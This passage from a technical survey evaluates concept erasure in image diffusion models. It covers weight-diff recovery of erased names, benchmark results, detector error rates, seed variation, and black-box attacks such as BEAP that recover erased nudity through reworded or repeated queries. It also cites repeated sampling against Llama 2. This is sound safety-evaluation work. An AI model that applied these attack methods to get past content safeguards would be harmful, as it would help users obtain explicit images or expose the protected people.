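The preserved concepts cancel out of the left-hand bracket, and each erased concept leaves one term that contains its embedding. The difference between the two sets of weights therefore shows what the developer erased.

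Other methods leave a less tidy record, so TRACER uses a more general procedure. For each changed matrix, it computes $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W$, which shows the input directions that the edit affected most. It combines these results across layers into a "footprint" $G$. It then represents each candidate word in the same space and measures how much of the footprint a set of words $S$ accounts for:

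$$\phi(S) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the directions of those words. TRACER adds the word that explains most of what is left, repeats this, and uses a sharp drop in confidence to estimate how many concepts the developer erased. Deng and colleagues report that it identifies the concepts accurately within seconds, between 150 and 137,000 times faster on image models than the alternatives they adapted.

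TRACER doesn't show that the edited model retains the concept, because removing a concept completely would also change the weights, and that change could still reveal the concept's name. An attacker also doesn't need TRACER to get the forbidden images, since the original model can already generate them. The main risk is to privacy. If a developer erases the likenesses of people who asked for protection, anyone with both the original and edited weights may be able to recover their names. Stable Diffusion's original weights are already public, so a developer who edits that model and publishes the result can't prevent the comparison.

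## M-ErasureBench and other shared benchmarks

Two teams can run the same attack on the same unlearning method and get very different scores. Under Ring-A-Bell, for example, Receler scored 1.38% in one evaluation and 61% in another. A shared benchmark gives every team the same conditions, so differences between scores should come from the models. To do this, it has to fix the target concepts, the prompts and their seeds, the attacks and their budgets, the base model, the detector, and the measure of retention.

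The base model matters because the same prompts are a much weaker test of Stable Diffusion 3.5 than of version 1.4, as the TEA results showed. For adaptive attacks, a benchmark can fix only the starting prompts, the number of added tokens and the number of search steps. A benchmark also needs to measure retention, because otherwise a model that could no longer generate images at all would rank first.

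### The three tracks of M-ErasureBench

*M-ErasureBench*, from December 2025, tests edited models with text, learned embeddings and inverted latents. It covers ESD, UCE and Receler, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The target concepts are aeroplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, which are the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

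The team began by generating 150 reference pictures of each class with the unedited model, using five simple wordings and 30 seeds. The other test sets start from these:

- For the adversarial prompts, Ring-A-Bell rewrites the five wordings.
- For the learned embeddings, textual inversion learns a separate vector from each reference picture in 1,500 steps.
- For the inverted latents, the team inverts each reference picture.

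The score is the concept reproduction rate, the percentage of generated images in which GroundingDINO detects the target. GroundingDINO is a detector that searches an image for objects named in text.

| Input | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
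| Embedding learned on the unedited model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, with noise added to the reference picture | – | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Latent inverted through the edited model, empty prompt | – | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Latent inverted through the unedited model, empty prompt | – | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent inverted through the unedited model, prompt naming the target | – | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

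The Ring-A-Bell prompts work on the unedited model, whose rate was 95.0%, so weak prompts can't explain Receler's 14.8%. But that average is a poor guide to how well Receler erased a particular class. Under the adversarial prompts, Receler's rate for automobiles rose from 50.7% to 78.9%, while its rates for cats, deer and horses fell to zero.

The text track also has no adaptive attack. In *Erased but Exploitable*, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against Receler on 70% of the nudity prompts, so Receler's score here may not stay low under a search that uses its weights.

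### Does Receler's resistance survive?

Receler resists learned embeddings only if the attacker lacks its weights. Embeddings learned on the unedited model reproduced the target in 12.4% of Receler's images, slightly less often than ordinary prompts did. Embeddings learned on the edited model reproduced it in 56.0%. They raised the rate for dogs to 92%, from 2% with ordinary prompts, but the rate for birds reached only 18%.

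Adding small random changes to the reference pictures made the vectors from the unedited model much more effective against ESD and UCE. The team suggests that the changes shift the learned vector's meaning, which could move it out of the region the edit blocks.

The resistance fails almost completely against inverted latents. With an empty prompt, Receler reproduced the target in 94.4% of images when the attacker had inverted the reference pictures through Receler itself, and in 79.0% when the attacker had used only the unedited model. GroundingDINO found the target in 96.1% of the reference pictures, so a rate of 94.4% means Receler rebuilt nearly every picture it received. These results are weak evidence about forgetting because the latent may have supplied the object, as in the inversion attacks described earlier.

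UCE's 95.2% is even simpler to explain. UCE changes how words affect the image, so its edit has little to act on when the prompt is empty, and the model presumably behaves much like Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the prompt named the target, UCE's rate fell to 34.7%. The latent track is most relevant to image-editing services, which often invert a user's picture before changing it, but a user who uploads a picture of an aeroplane and gets nearly the same picture back gains little.

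Inverting the pictures through Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4 raised the rate with an empty prompt from 57.3% to 89.9% for ESD and from 79.0% to 90.5% for Receler. *M-ErasureBench* attributes such increases to the mismatch between the two versions, but the mismatch does not easily explain why UCE's rate fell from 95.2% to 78.1%.

The benchmark comes with a defence, IRECE, which uses attention maps to locate the target during generation and replaces that region of the latent with noise. It reduced the rates for latents inverted through the edited model from 93–95% to 35–54%. A user who controls the code can switch IRECE off, as with Safe Latent Diffusion.

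M-ErasureBench covers a wider range of inputs than most tests, but only for everyday objects. It doesn't test nudity, artistic styles or celebrities, and it has no score for retention.

### UnlearnCanvas, Six-CD and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

UnlearnCanvas (2024) is a dataset of stylised images for testing whether a model can forget targets it has learned. Supplying the images gives testers more control than relying on Stable Diffusion's original training data. Because the dataset focuses on style, testers can't use it to check whether an edit prevents harmful images.

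Six-CD covers more kinds of concept: general harm, nudity, celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and artistic styles. It also measures whether the model retains other content, both on unrelated prompts and in the rest of a prompt that names the target. After an edit against nudity, for example, a prompt for a naked person on a beach should still produce a person on a beach. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* that Six-CD ignores image quality and robustness, and that its results depend on existing detectors. Six-CD is therefore useful for measuring what an edit does under ordinary use, but it tests the worst case only if testers add their own attacks.

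The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (2024) aims to evaluate several aspects of unlearning together. Like the other benchmarks, it has a predefined list of concepts, so a developer who wants to erase something else has to rely on results for the most similar concept listed. Receler's very different results on automobiles and horses in M-ErasureBench suggest that this can be misleading.

Liu and colleagues built their own benchmark to fill some of these gaps. It compares ten methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, and scores forgetting, preservation, image quality, robustness and efficiency. The robustness score comes from UnlearnDiffAtk, an adaptive search. AdvUnlearn was the most robust on most tasks but not on Van Gogh's style, although its developers had reported that the same attack succeeded only 2% of the time on that style. No method did well on every measure, and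 preservation and robustness were the weakest areas.

### Letting a language model write the test

A predefined list is less of a limitation if software can write a new test for any concept. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) presents autoeval-dmun, a tool that does this. The user names a target, and a language model proposes related concepts and ranks them by similarity to it. The tool then compares the original and edited models' pictures of the ten closest concepts to see how much the edit damaged each one.

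In a test that erased Formula 1 cars, concepts that the language model ranked closer to the target generally suffered more damage. Rankings from more capable language models tended to match the damage better. However, each damage score is a rough estimate because it compares only 30 images from each model.

The language model also writes attack prompts, which either misspell the target or describe it without naming it. Yeats and colleagues tested these prompts on models edited with ESD and Receler to remove Mickey Mouse and Van Gogh's style. Every attack prompt for Mickey Mouse produced him more often than a prompt with his name did. Some prompts for Van Gogh's style raised the rate at which it appeared by 60 to 80 percentage points.

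They also applied Concept Ablation to FLUX.1-dev so that prompts for a Formula 1 car would give an ordinary car. The plain prompt produced a Formula 1 car in 100% of images before the edit and 0% after. The best attack prompt raised this to 20%.

This experiment used CLIP to label each picture either "Formula 1 car" or "car". Any single-seat racing car would probably count as a success, even if it looked nothing like a Formula 1 car to an enthusiast. A detailed prompt could also have described part of the car, which would re-teach the model the concept rather than test recall.

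The tool tests what a person could get by describing the target in plain language, which optimised prompts miss. But it doesn't refine its prompts using the edited model's images, so a persistent user might do better. As with Ring-A-Bell, testers would have to share the finished list of prompts to compare results.

### Thresholds and body parts

All of these scores depend on a detector, which leaves the tester a lot of freedom. For nudity, NudeNet gives each exposed body part it finds a confidence between 0 and 1, and the tester chooses what confidence counts as a detection and which body parts count as nudity.

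*GEM* (2026) and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) set the NudeNet detection threshold at 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet gives many false positives at lower values. However, a higher threshold also excludes real nudity that NudeNet detects with less confidence.

The list of body parts may matter even more. *Beyond Text Prompts* includes feet, armpits and bellies, whereas Liu and colleagues count only breasts, genitals, buttocks and the anus. *RealEra* (2024) breaks NudeNet's results on I2P down by body part. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 381 of the 743 detections were armpits, bellies or feet. For MACE, the share was even larger, at 75 of 111. MACE therefore scores 111 with the long list but only 36 without these three body parts, on the same images.

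### Measured error rates

Liu and colleagues tested the common detectors on images from the unedited Stable Diffusion. For nudity, they used 4,000 images from prompts that asked for it and 4,000 from the same kinds of prompt without it. They report recall, the share of target images that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged images that really show the target. Since the two groups are equally large, recall $r$ and precision $p$ also give the false-positive rate:

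$$f = \frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

| Detector and target | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, nudity | 56.86% | 99.58% | 0.24% |
| Q16, nudity | 5.78% | 88.38% | 0.76% |
| ResNet-50, church | 75.80% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, parachute | 70.20% | 99.86% | 0.10% |

NudeNet missed over 40% of the images meant to show nudity. Some of these may not have turned out nude, but NudeNet also missed 27% of 300 generated images hand-picked for obvious nudity. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), NudeNet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was also modest, at 0.624 on AI-generated images and 0.650 on real ones.

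Q16 missed almost all of the nudity, so it's a poor choice for detecting it. The result doesn't show how well Q16 recognises violence or illegal activity, which is what the original UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark used it for.

The low false-positive rates come from an easy test. The images without nudity showed ordinary clothed people, and many of the images without churches showed things like birds and chairs. An edited model under attack produces much more ambiguous pictures, such as blurred bodies or half-finished buildings.

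### The same attacks under a stricter rule

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *VisualErase* that NudeNet can perform badly on such pictures. Their unlearning method trains the denoiser to turn noisy pictures of the target into edited versions without it. When they attacked the model with UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases at a threshold of 0.45. Under a stricter rule, none of the 36 contained recognisable explicit nudity. NudeNet had reacted to blur, male torsos, clothed people, armour and puppets.

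The stricter rule relies mainly on LlavaGuard, which must find both recognisable anatomy and a nude figure. It also requires either a very confident answer about the anatomy or a NudeNet confidence of at least 0.70. Bare male chests, underwear and swimwear don't count. The table compares the two ways of scoring.

| Model | No attack, NudeNet | No attack, stricter rule | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk, stricter rule |
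|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.1% | 35.6% | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 21.2% | 2.5% | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| MACE | 10.2% | 0.0% | 81.7% | 7.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.5% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| STEREO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| VisualErase | 1.7% | 0.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% |

ESD's rate falls from 76.1%, the same as in the 2023 benchmark, to 5.6%. Part of this drop comes from a narrower definition of nudity rather than from detector errors. The attack still makes ESD worse under both definitions, but 76% greatly overstates the share of explicit pictures.

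The choice of rule also favours VisualErase, which looks less robust than AdvUnlearn and STEREO under NudeNet but at least as robust under the rule its developers chose. The developers did hide from the evaluator which model and attack had produced each image. They set the thresholds on 83 labelled images, where the rule missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. Because the thresholds were fitted to these images, the rule's error rate on new ones is probably higher. Judging by the percentages, ESD also seems to have been tested on 142 prompts and VisualErase on only 118, so their results may not be fully comparable.

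Farashah and colleagues found a similar gap between NudeNet and LlavaGuard on FLUX.1-dev, and suggest that the model's more realistic skin may trigger NudeNet more often. But even LlavaGuard flagged 16.46% of the images from Ring-A-Bell prompts after they erased nudity with TEA, down from 46.84%.

Other detectors have similar problems. When Xiang and colleagues attacked a VisualErase model edited to forget Taylor Swift, the detector counted eight pictures from three attacks as successes, but the researchers say none looked like her. They dropped the numerical comparison for tench because the classifier kept labelling fishing scenes and other fish as tench. This also casts some doubt on the tench scores in the UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark, which used a classifier trained on the same categories.

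### How false positives change a low score

Let $T$ be the true share of images that show the concept. The detector then reports

$$A = rT + f(1-T)$$

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 images from an attacked model show nudity, a true rate of 3%. A detector that catches all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless images adds about 49 false successes, so the reported success rate is 7.9%. If 700 images showed nudity, the same detector would add only 15, and the reported rate would be 71.5% instead of 70%. False positives therefore inflate the reported rate most for models that developers describe as robust. They also make these models harder to compare, since a second model with a true rate of 1% would score 6.0%, close to the first model's 7.9%.

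Missed images lower the score instead. With NudeNet's measured recall of 57% and false-positive rate of 0.24%, the model with a true rate of 3% would score 1.9%.

Testers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$T = \frac{A-f}{r-f}$$

Correcting for NudeNet's measured error rates raises a reported 5% to 8.4%. But the same correction raises ESD's 76% to 134%, which is impossible. The images counted in ESD's score must be easier for NudeNet to flag than those on which Liu and colleagues measured its recall. To correct a score, a tester therefore has to label a sample of images from the same attack and model.

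The problem gets worse if the attack uses the same detector to decide when to stop. Suppose an attack generates an image after each of 40 steps and ends as soon as the detector flags one. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.24%, and assuming that errors on different images are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.0024)^{40} \approx 9\%$$

With a rate of 1% per image, it is 33%. Checking the final image with a different detector would remove many of these false successes, but it could also underestimate the attack, because a search that stopped at a false alarm might have found a real success if it had continued.

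Defences can reuse detectors too. Xiang and colleagues used the same celebrity detector to check their training pictures and to score the finished model. Their model could therefore have learned to avoid the features this detector uses while keeping some that a person would recognise.

### When a clean score comes from a bad picture

When a detector doesn't find the target in an image, the image may be a good picture without the target or a useless one. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* warns that a low rate of flagged images doesn't show that the images still fit their prompts. EraseDiff is an extreme case because it generates much the same picture for every prompt.

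FID and CLIP score on everyday captions can miss such damage. Liu and colleagues used an object detector to check whether images generated from nudity prompts contained people. Models edited with methods such as Receler drew no person in up to 38.58% of cases. Forget-Me-Not preserved people best, but it hardly reduced nudity in the UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark.

VisualErase sometimes covers the body with clothes and sometimes blurs it, and the stricter rule counts both as successful suppression. This may be good enough for a service that only wants to avoid explicit pictures, but a user who asked for a portrait would notice the difference. A benchmark could record it by separately counting images that show the target, images that follow the rest of the prompt without it, and images that do neither.

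## Random seeds and repeated queries: failures that one try per prompt does not show

Shared benchmarks fix the seeds so that every model gets the same test, and many draw only one image per prompt. Ordinary users usually get a new random seed each time and can try again. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, which also ran the Ring-A-Bell tests on Receler described earlier, measures the effect of changing only the seed, without rewording the prompt or optimising the initial latent as IVO does.

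Komaei Koma and colleagues used 200 nudity prompts from Six-CD. They generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's own seed, then 20 per prompt with random seeds, and counted an image as a failure if OpenNSFW2 flagged it. The last column of the table covers only the prompts that did not fail on the benchmark seed. It gives the share of images that showed nudity when those prompts were run with 20 other seeds.

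| Model | Failures, benchmark seed (200 images) | Failures, random seeds (4,000 images) | Failure rate for prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 169 (84.5%) | 3,408 (85.2%) | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 152 (76.0%) | 3,245 (81.1%) | 55% |
| SAFREE | 82 (41.0%) | 1,436 (35.9%) | 31% |
| UCE | 71 (35.5%) | 1,339 (33.5%) | 25% |
| MACE | 61 (30.5%) | 1,235 (30.9%) | 22% |
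| EAP | 65 (32.5%) | 1,142 (28.6%) | 25% |
| Receler | 39 (19.5%) | 693 (17.3%) | 12% |
| ESD | 28 (14.0%) | 510 (12.8%) | 7% |
| ACE | 28 (14.0%) | 491 (12.3%) | 4% |
| SalUn | 4 (2.0%) | 88 (2.2%) | 1% |

The study's summary figure is nearly 1,000 failures in 4,000 images, but the counts for edited models range from 88 to 3,245. The study also reports that a new seed brings the concept back in up to 55% of generations. The 55% is for Forget-Me-Not, which had already failed on 152 of the 200 prompts with the benchmark seed, so no tester would have thought it safe. The rates for the other methods range from 1% to 31%.

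One image per prompt, made with the benchmark seed, is enough to estimate how often a model fails overall, but not to identify which prompts are safe. ESD failed on 14.0% of images with that seed and 12.8% with random ones, and most of the other methods show a similarly small difference. But of the images made with random seeds from the 172 prompts ESD had passed, 7%, or about 240, showed nudity. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't report how many prompts failed at least once, so these failures could all come from a dozen prompts that fail on nearly every random seed, or they could include at least one from each of the 172.

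Failure depends on both the prompt and the seed, so a clean first image is some evidence that the prompt is less likely to fail with other seeds. If the 20 other seeds are the ones used for the 4,000 images, the 28 prompts that ESD had failed on produced the remaining 270 or so failures, which is nearly half of the images from those prompts.

### Why some seeds might escape the edit

Komaei Koma and colleagues call this pattern "probabilistic forgetting" and attribute it to how developers sample noise during unlearning. Methods such as ESD generate their own training images, each from a random draw of initial noise. As the edit takes effect, more of these draws produce clean images, from which the model learns little, and only an occasional draw still produces nudity. Longer training would cover more of those draws, but every extra step can also damage the model's other abilities.

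Their remedy, adaptive noise sampling, concentrates the training on noise that still produces the concept. Let $A(x_T,c)$ be a classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the image generated from initial noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$ shows the concept. Ideally, the developer would draw noise from

$$U(x_T\mid c) = \frac{A(x_T,c)\,\mathcal{N}(x_T;0,I)}{Z(c)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x_T;0,I)$ is the usual normal distribution and $Z(c)$ is the average confidence over that distribution. Nobody can sample from $U$ directly, but importance sampling gives the same average loss using ordinary noise:

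$$\mathbb{E}_{U}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{N}}\left[\frac{A(x_T,c)}{Z(c)}\,\mathcal{L}\right]$$

In each training step, the developer draws 20 noise vectors, generates an image from each with the current model, and scores the images. With $a_i$ for the score of image $i$, its weight in the loss is

$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\frac{1}{20}\sum_j a_j + \gamma}$$

If two of the 20 images score 0.9 and the others score 0, the average is 0.09, so the two images get a weight of about 10 each and the rest get 0. The small constant $\gamma$, set to 0.0001, prevents division by zero when all the images are clean. To save memory, the update uses only the four images with the largest weights. The method leaves the original unlearning loss unchanged, so developers can add it to any unlearning method that trains in steps, but not to a closed-form edit such as UCE.

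The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than the evidence that the remedy works. The unedited model produces nudity in 85% of images from the test prompts, so informative noise is probably common at the start of training and can become rare only later. Another experiment drew only four noise vectors per step and used all of them, which kept the weighting but removed the search through a larger pool. ESD's failures still fell from 510 to 238, compared with 201 under the full method, and ACE's fell from 491 to 95, compared with 60. If the main problem were that informative noise is too rare for ordinary sampling to find, four draws should have helped much less.

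The study also maps 4,000 noise vectors onto a plane and shows the concept surviving in a few patches. This map is hard to interpret because random vectors with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so neighbours on the plane may have little in common. The improvement may also come from the classifier, which gives the training process information about what nudity looks like that the original methods don't have.

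### What the reweighted training achieves

The table compares four unlearning methods with and without adaptive noise sampling. The attack columns give success rates on the same pairs of models.

| Method | Failures in 4,000 images | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 → 201 | 45.68% → 35.55% | 76.35% → 23.28% |
| ACE | 491 → 60 | 0.20% → 0.00% | 2.81% → 2.42% |
| EAP | 1,142 → 638 | 53.13% → 32.38% | 21.74% → 15.58% |
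| Receler | 693 → 326 | 1.38% → 0.43% | 19.14% → 11.88% |

Failures without an attack fell by 44% to 88%. Every attack score fell too, although the training used no adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD fell the most, by more than two thirds. Against Ring-A-Bell, the same ESD model improved by only ten points, and an attacker with a ready-made list of prompts would still succeed about a third of the time. These results are more reliable than most comparisons between methods because each model is compared with its own original version, which uses the same unlearning loss and faces the same attacks.

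Komaei Koma and colleagues trained with NudeNet and tested with OpenNSFW2, so the models couldn't score well merely by learning to avoid the test detector. They also asked five people to label 2,000 images per method, and report that the labels closely match the automatic results. Both measures improved, but their rates differ. People found nudity in 24.0% of ESD's images, about twice OpenNSFW2's 12.8%. The rate from human labels then fell to 2.75%, a larger improvement than the detector showed. For Receler, the rate from human labels fell by a third, from 33.0% to 21.8%, while the detector's fell by more than half.

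Both measures of retention, image quality and the match between image and prompt, improved for ESD and Receler but worsened slightly for EAP. Training also takes longer, for example seven and a half hours instead of four and a half for ESD on one A100 graphics card.

Reweighting reduced failures less on two newer image generators. The number of failures fell by 25% on Stable Diffusion 3, edited with a method called DUO, and by 30% on FLUX.1-dev, edited with EraseAnything. After reweighting, the FLUX model still produced nudity in 703 of 4,000 images.

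### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let $p$ be the chance that one image from a given prompt shows the concept. If each try uses a fresh random seed, the tries are independent, and the chance of at least one failure in $n$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $n = 50$, this is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

| Chance per image | 1 image | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
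| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 13% (about ESD's average rate) | 13% | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A test with one image per prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a user who keeps trying will see. If a prompt has a 5% failure rate, the model passes the test 19 times out of 20, but a user who generates 50 images has a 92% chance of seeing the concept at least once. After one clean image, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 95%. After 20 images, all clean, the limit is 14%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

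The formula applies to a single prompt, and using it with an average over many prompts can greatly overestimate how many will fail. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 200 prompts when a tester draws one image from each. If every prompt has a 5% chance of failing, about 185 of them will fail at least once in 50 tries. If 20 prompts fail half the time and the other 180 never fail, only those 20 will. The one-image failure rate is 5% on average in both cases. The formula gives the highest possible answer because any variation in risk between prompts lowers the share that fail at least once. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to draw many images from each prompt and count the prompts with at least one failure.

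A low failure rate per image can still make failure likely over repeated tries. When Komaei Koma and colleagues erased golf balls with EAP, a classifier found golf balls in none of 500 images. With adaptive noise sampling, it found them in 2.8%. They describe the average increase across ten objects as negligible, but at the golf ball rate of 2.8%, 50 tries would produce at least one golf ball about 76% of the time.

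### BEAP: up to 100 images per starting prompt

*Erased but Exploitable* introduces BEAP, a black-box attack that repeatedly queries the unlearned model. The attacker knows which concept the developer erased and starts with a prompt that describes it. They can send the model any text but see only the images it returns. The search is limited to 100 images per starting prompt and can end early if it succeeds.

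The tests use the same 200 I2P prompts and five unlearned models as the study's UnlearnDiffAtk baseline. The search uses NudeNet to evaluate its images, but the reported success rate is based on OpenNSFW2, which the search does not use. A stricter score also requires the image to meet thresholds for visual quality and similarity to the starting prompt.

| Model | Original prompts, one image | BEAP | Original prompts, stricter score | BEAP, stricter score |
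|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50% | – | 17% | – |
| UCE | 6% | 99% | 0% | 28% |
| ESD | 46% | 95% | 17% | 69% |
| MACE | 12% | 97% | 2% | 42% |
| SPM | 46% | 99% | 15% | 72% |
| Receler | 26% | 99% | 9% | 55% |

BEAP's average attack success rate over the five edited models is 97.8%, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which has full access to the weights. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against MACE was only 22%, much lower than against the other models, but MACE resisted BEAP no better than the others did, so its low score came from the limits of UnlearnDiffAtk's search.

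Under the stricter score, the averages are 53.2% for BEAP and 18.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk. BEAP has an advantage here because its search, unlike UnlearnDiffAtk's, also aims for quality and similarity. The standard is also hard to meet, since only 17% of the unedited model's images reach it. Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute UCE's 28% mostly to the generally poor quality of its images.

The study reports an average of 32.1 images per prompt, but only for the looser score. Successful attacks on UCE took an average of 3.2 rounds of ten images by the looser score and 9.0 by the stricter one. If each failed search counts as the full 100 images, the stricter score takes about 87 images per prompt. The gap suggests that the looser score counts the first image OpenNSFW2 flags, even though the search would continue until an image passed every requirement. If so, any of up to 100 images per prompt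 could trigger a false alarm, and the study doesn't measure OpenNSFW2's error rate on these images.

### How much could selection alone explain?

BEAP's 97.8% is a best-of-100 score, while the 50% for the unedited model comes from one image per prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares such a mismatch to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. The paper is about attacks on language models, but the same problem arises here. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't run BEAP on the unedited model, and they don't give the original prompts 100 tries in either the main experiments or the appendix.

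The published figures are consistent with almost any answer. If every prompt had the same chance of failing as its model's average, 100 independent images would produce nudity for 99.8% of prompts even with UCE, which has the lowest rate at 6%. That is more than BEAP achieved. At the other extreme, if prompts that passed the first time never failed, selection would add nothing to the 27.2% average for the original prompts. The seed experiments suggest that the truth lies in between, because prompts that pass on one seed often fail on another.

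Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repetition alone can turn a language model's perfect safety score into a poor one. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, without changing the wording, and sampled 100 answers to each. The model never complied when they sampled only one answer per request. With 100 answers, the success rate was 50% when a language model graded them and 100% when a simple check looked for refusal phrases, though many of the answers the simple check counted as successes were incoherent or off topic. This result does not establish the corresponding rate for image models.

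BEAP keeps the seed that I2P assigns to each starting prompt and varies only the wording, so it would need two controls. Repeating the original prompt with that seed would return the same picture each time, so the first control would send it with 100 random seeds, to show what an ordinary user could get by trying again. The second would keep the seed and send 100 rewordings chosen without looking at any results, to show how much the search contributes. In the original UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark, adding random text to the prompts with 40 tries raised the success rate against ESD from 20% to 58%, so unguided changes in wording could account for much of BEAP's success.

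Selection does not seem to be the whole explanation. When the team varied the number of images per round, the success rate against UCE rose from 63% with five images to 95% with ten, then fell to 77% with fifteen. If only selection mattered, more images should not lower the success rate, so the choice of prompts must also have an effect, unless results vary a great deal between runs.

The other result comes from a small test on golf balls. Receler generated none for 50 original prompts, but BEAP succeeded on 92% of them. Repeated tries alone could explain both figures. If each image had a 2.5% chance of showing a golf ball, 50 images would include none more than a quarter of the time, and 100 tries would succeed 92% of the time. But *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports that Receler generated no golf balls in 500 images with different seeds, which makes a rate above 0.6% unlikely. At that rate,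 100 tries would succeed only 45% of the time. If the two studies' Receler models are alike, changing the seed can't explain BEAP's 92%, although unguided rewording still might. The Receler models may differ, however, because the two studies' UCE models clearly do. UCE generated golf balls for 88% of the original prompts in one study and in 0.8% of images in the other.

BEAP's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk also needs caution, because UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original prompt while BEAP can replace the whole text. Readers also can't compare the two budgets without knowing UnlearnDiffAtk's number of steps, and the budget can determine which attack does better. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two attacks on a language model to five answers each, and cut one attack's parallel searches to one, a 32-point lead became a 50-point deficit. A budget of 100 images isn't a natural limit either, since the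 success rates Mansi and colleagues measured were still rising at 10,000 queries.

Selection matters less if the question is whether a persistent user can get the forbidden picture. If a service allows 100 tries, its users can use all of them, and the developer has to count any forbidden picture they get. BEAP's results show that such a user would usually succeed against these five models, subject to detector errors. They don't show how dangerous each successful prompt would be if the user shared it, because that depends on how often the prompt works with new seeds, and the study tests it with only one.

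## Certified bounds on how often an erased concept returns

An attack's success rate depends on how many queries the tester allows. Mansi and colleagues measured this effect on three versions of SD-Turbo, a variant of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few denoising steps. They suppressed sexual content in one version with ESD, in another with UCE, and in the third with TraSCE, which steers each generation without changing the weights. They attacked all three with Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D, using five random seeds for each query budget.

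| Method | Success with 100 queries | Success with 10,000 queries | Highest of the five seeds at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

All three rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, but a rising rate doesn't show that the model produces the concept often. A long search can succeed most of the time even against a model that rarely produces it. By the formula for repeated tries, a chance of about one in 9,500 per query would give a success rate of 1% after 100 queries, 10% after 1,000 and 65% after 10,000, close to the figures for UCE. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this formula may not describe adaptive attacks.

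Mansi and colleagues propose to put an upper limit on how often the concept appears, which they call a certificate.

### What the certificate measures

The certificate covers a neighbourhood of embeddings around a prompt that names the erased concept. With $x_c$ for the embedding of that prompt, and $U_c$ for a matrix whose columns are directions related to the concept, the neighbourhood is

$$S_r(c) = \{x_c + U_c\alpha : \lVert\alpha\rVert_2 \le r\}$$

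The tester chooses a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}_c$ over this neighbourhood. The quantity to bound is the chance that an embedding drawn from it, together with random initial noise $\xi$, gives an image $g_{\theta'}(x,\xi)$ that shows the concept:

$$p^* = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c,\,\xi}\left[O(g_{\theta'}(x,\xi)) = 1\right]$$

As before, $O$ is a perfect judge. Nobody has such a judge, and nobody can try every embedding, so Mansi and colleagues estimate $p^*$ from samples and add allowances for everything that could make the estimate too low.

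The sampling has three steps. The first steers the embedding $x$ of an ordinary prompt about the concept to a nearby point, $x - s(x\cdot\hat{d})\hat{d}$, where $s$ sets the distance. For the direction $\hat{d}$, Mansi and colleagues use the weights of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained to separate prompts about the concept from neutral ones. In the second step, another logistic regression tests whether the steered embedding still carries the concept. If it does, the unlearned model generates an image from it in the third step, and a third classifier tests whether the image shows the concept.

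The definition allows many directions, but the experiments use only one. The samples therefore lie on short line segments through the prompts' embeddings, in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more.

### From four estimates to one bound

Let $F$ be the event that steering fails, meaning that the steered embedding no longer carries the concept. The concept can appear in the final image after a failure or after a success, so

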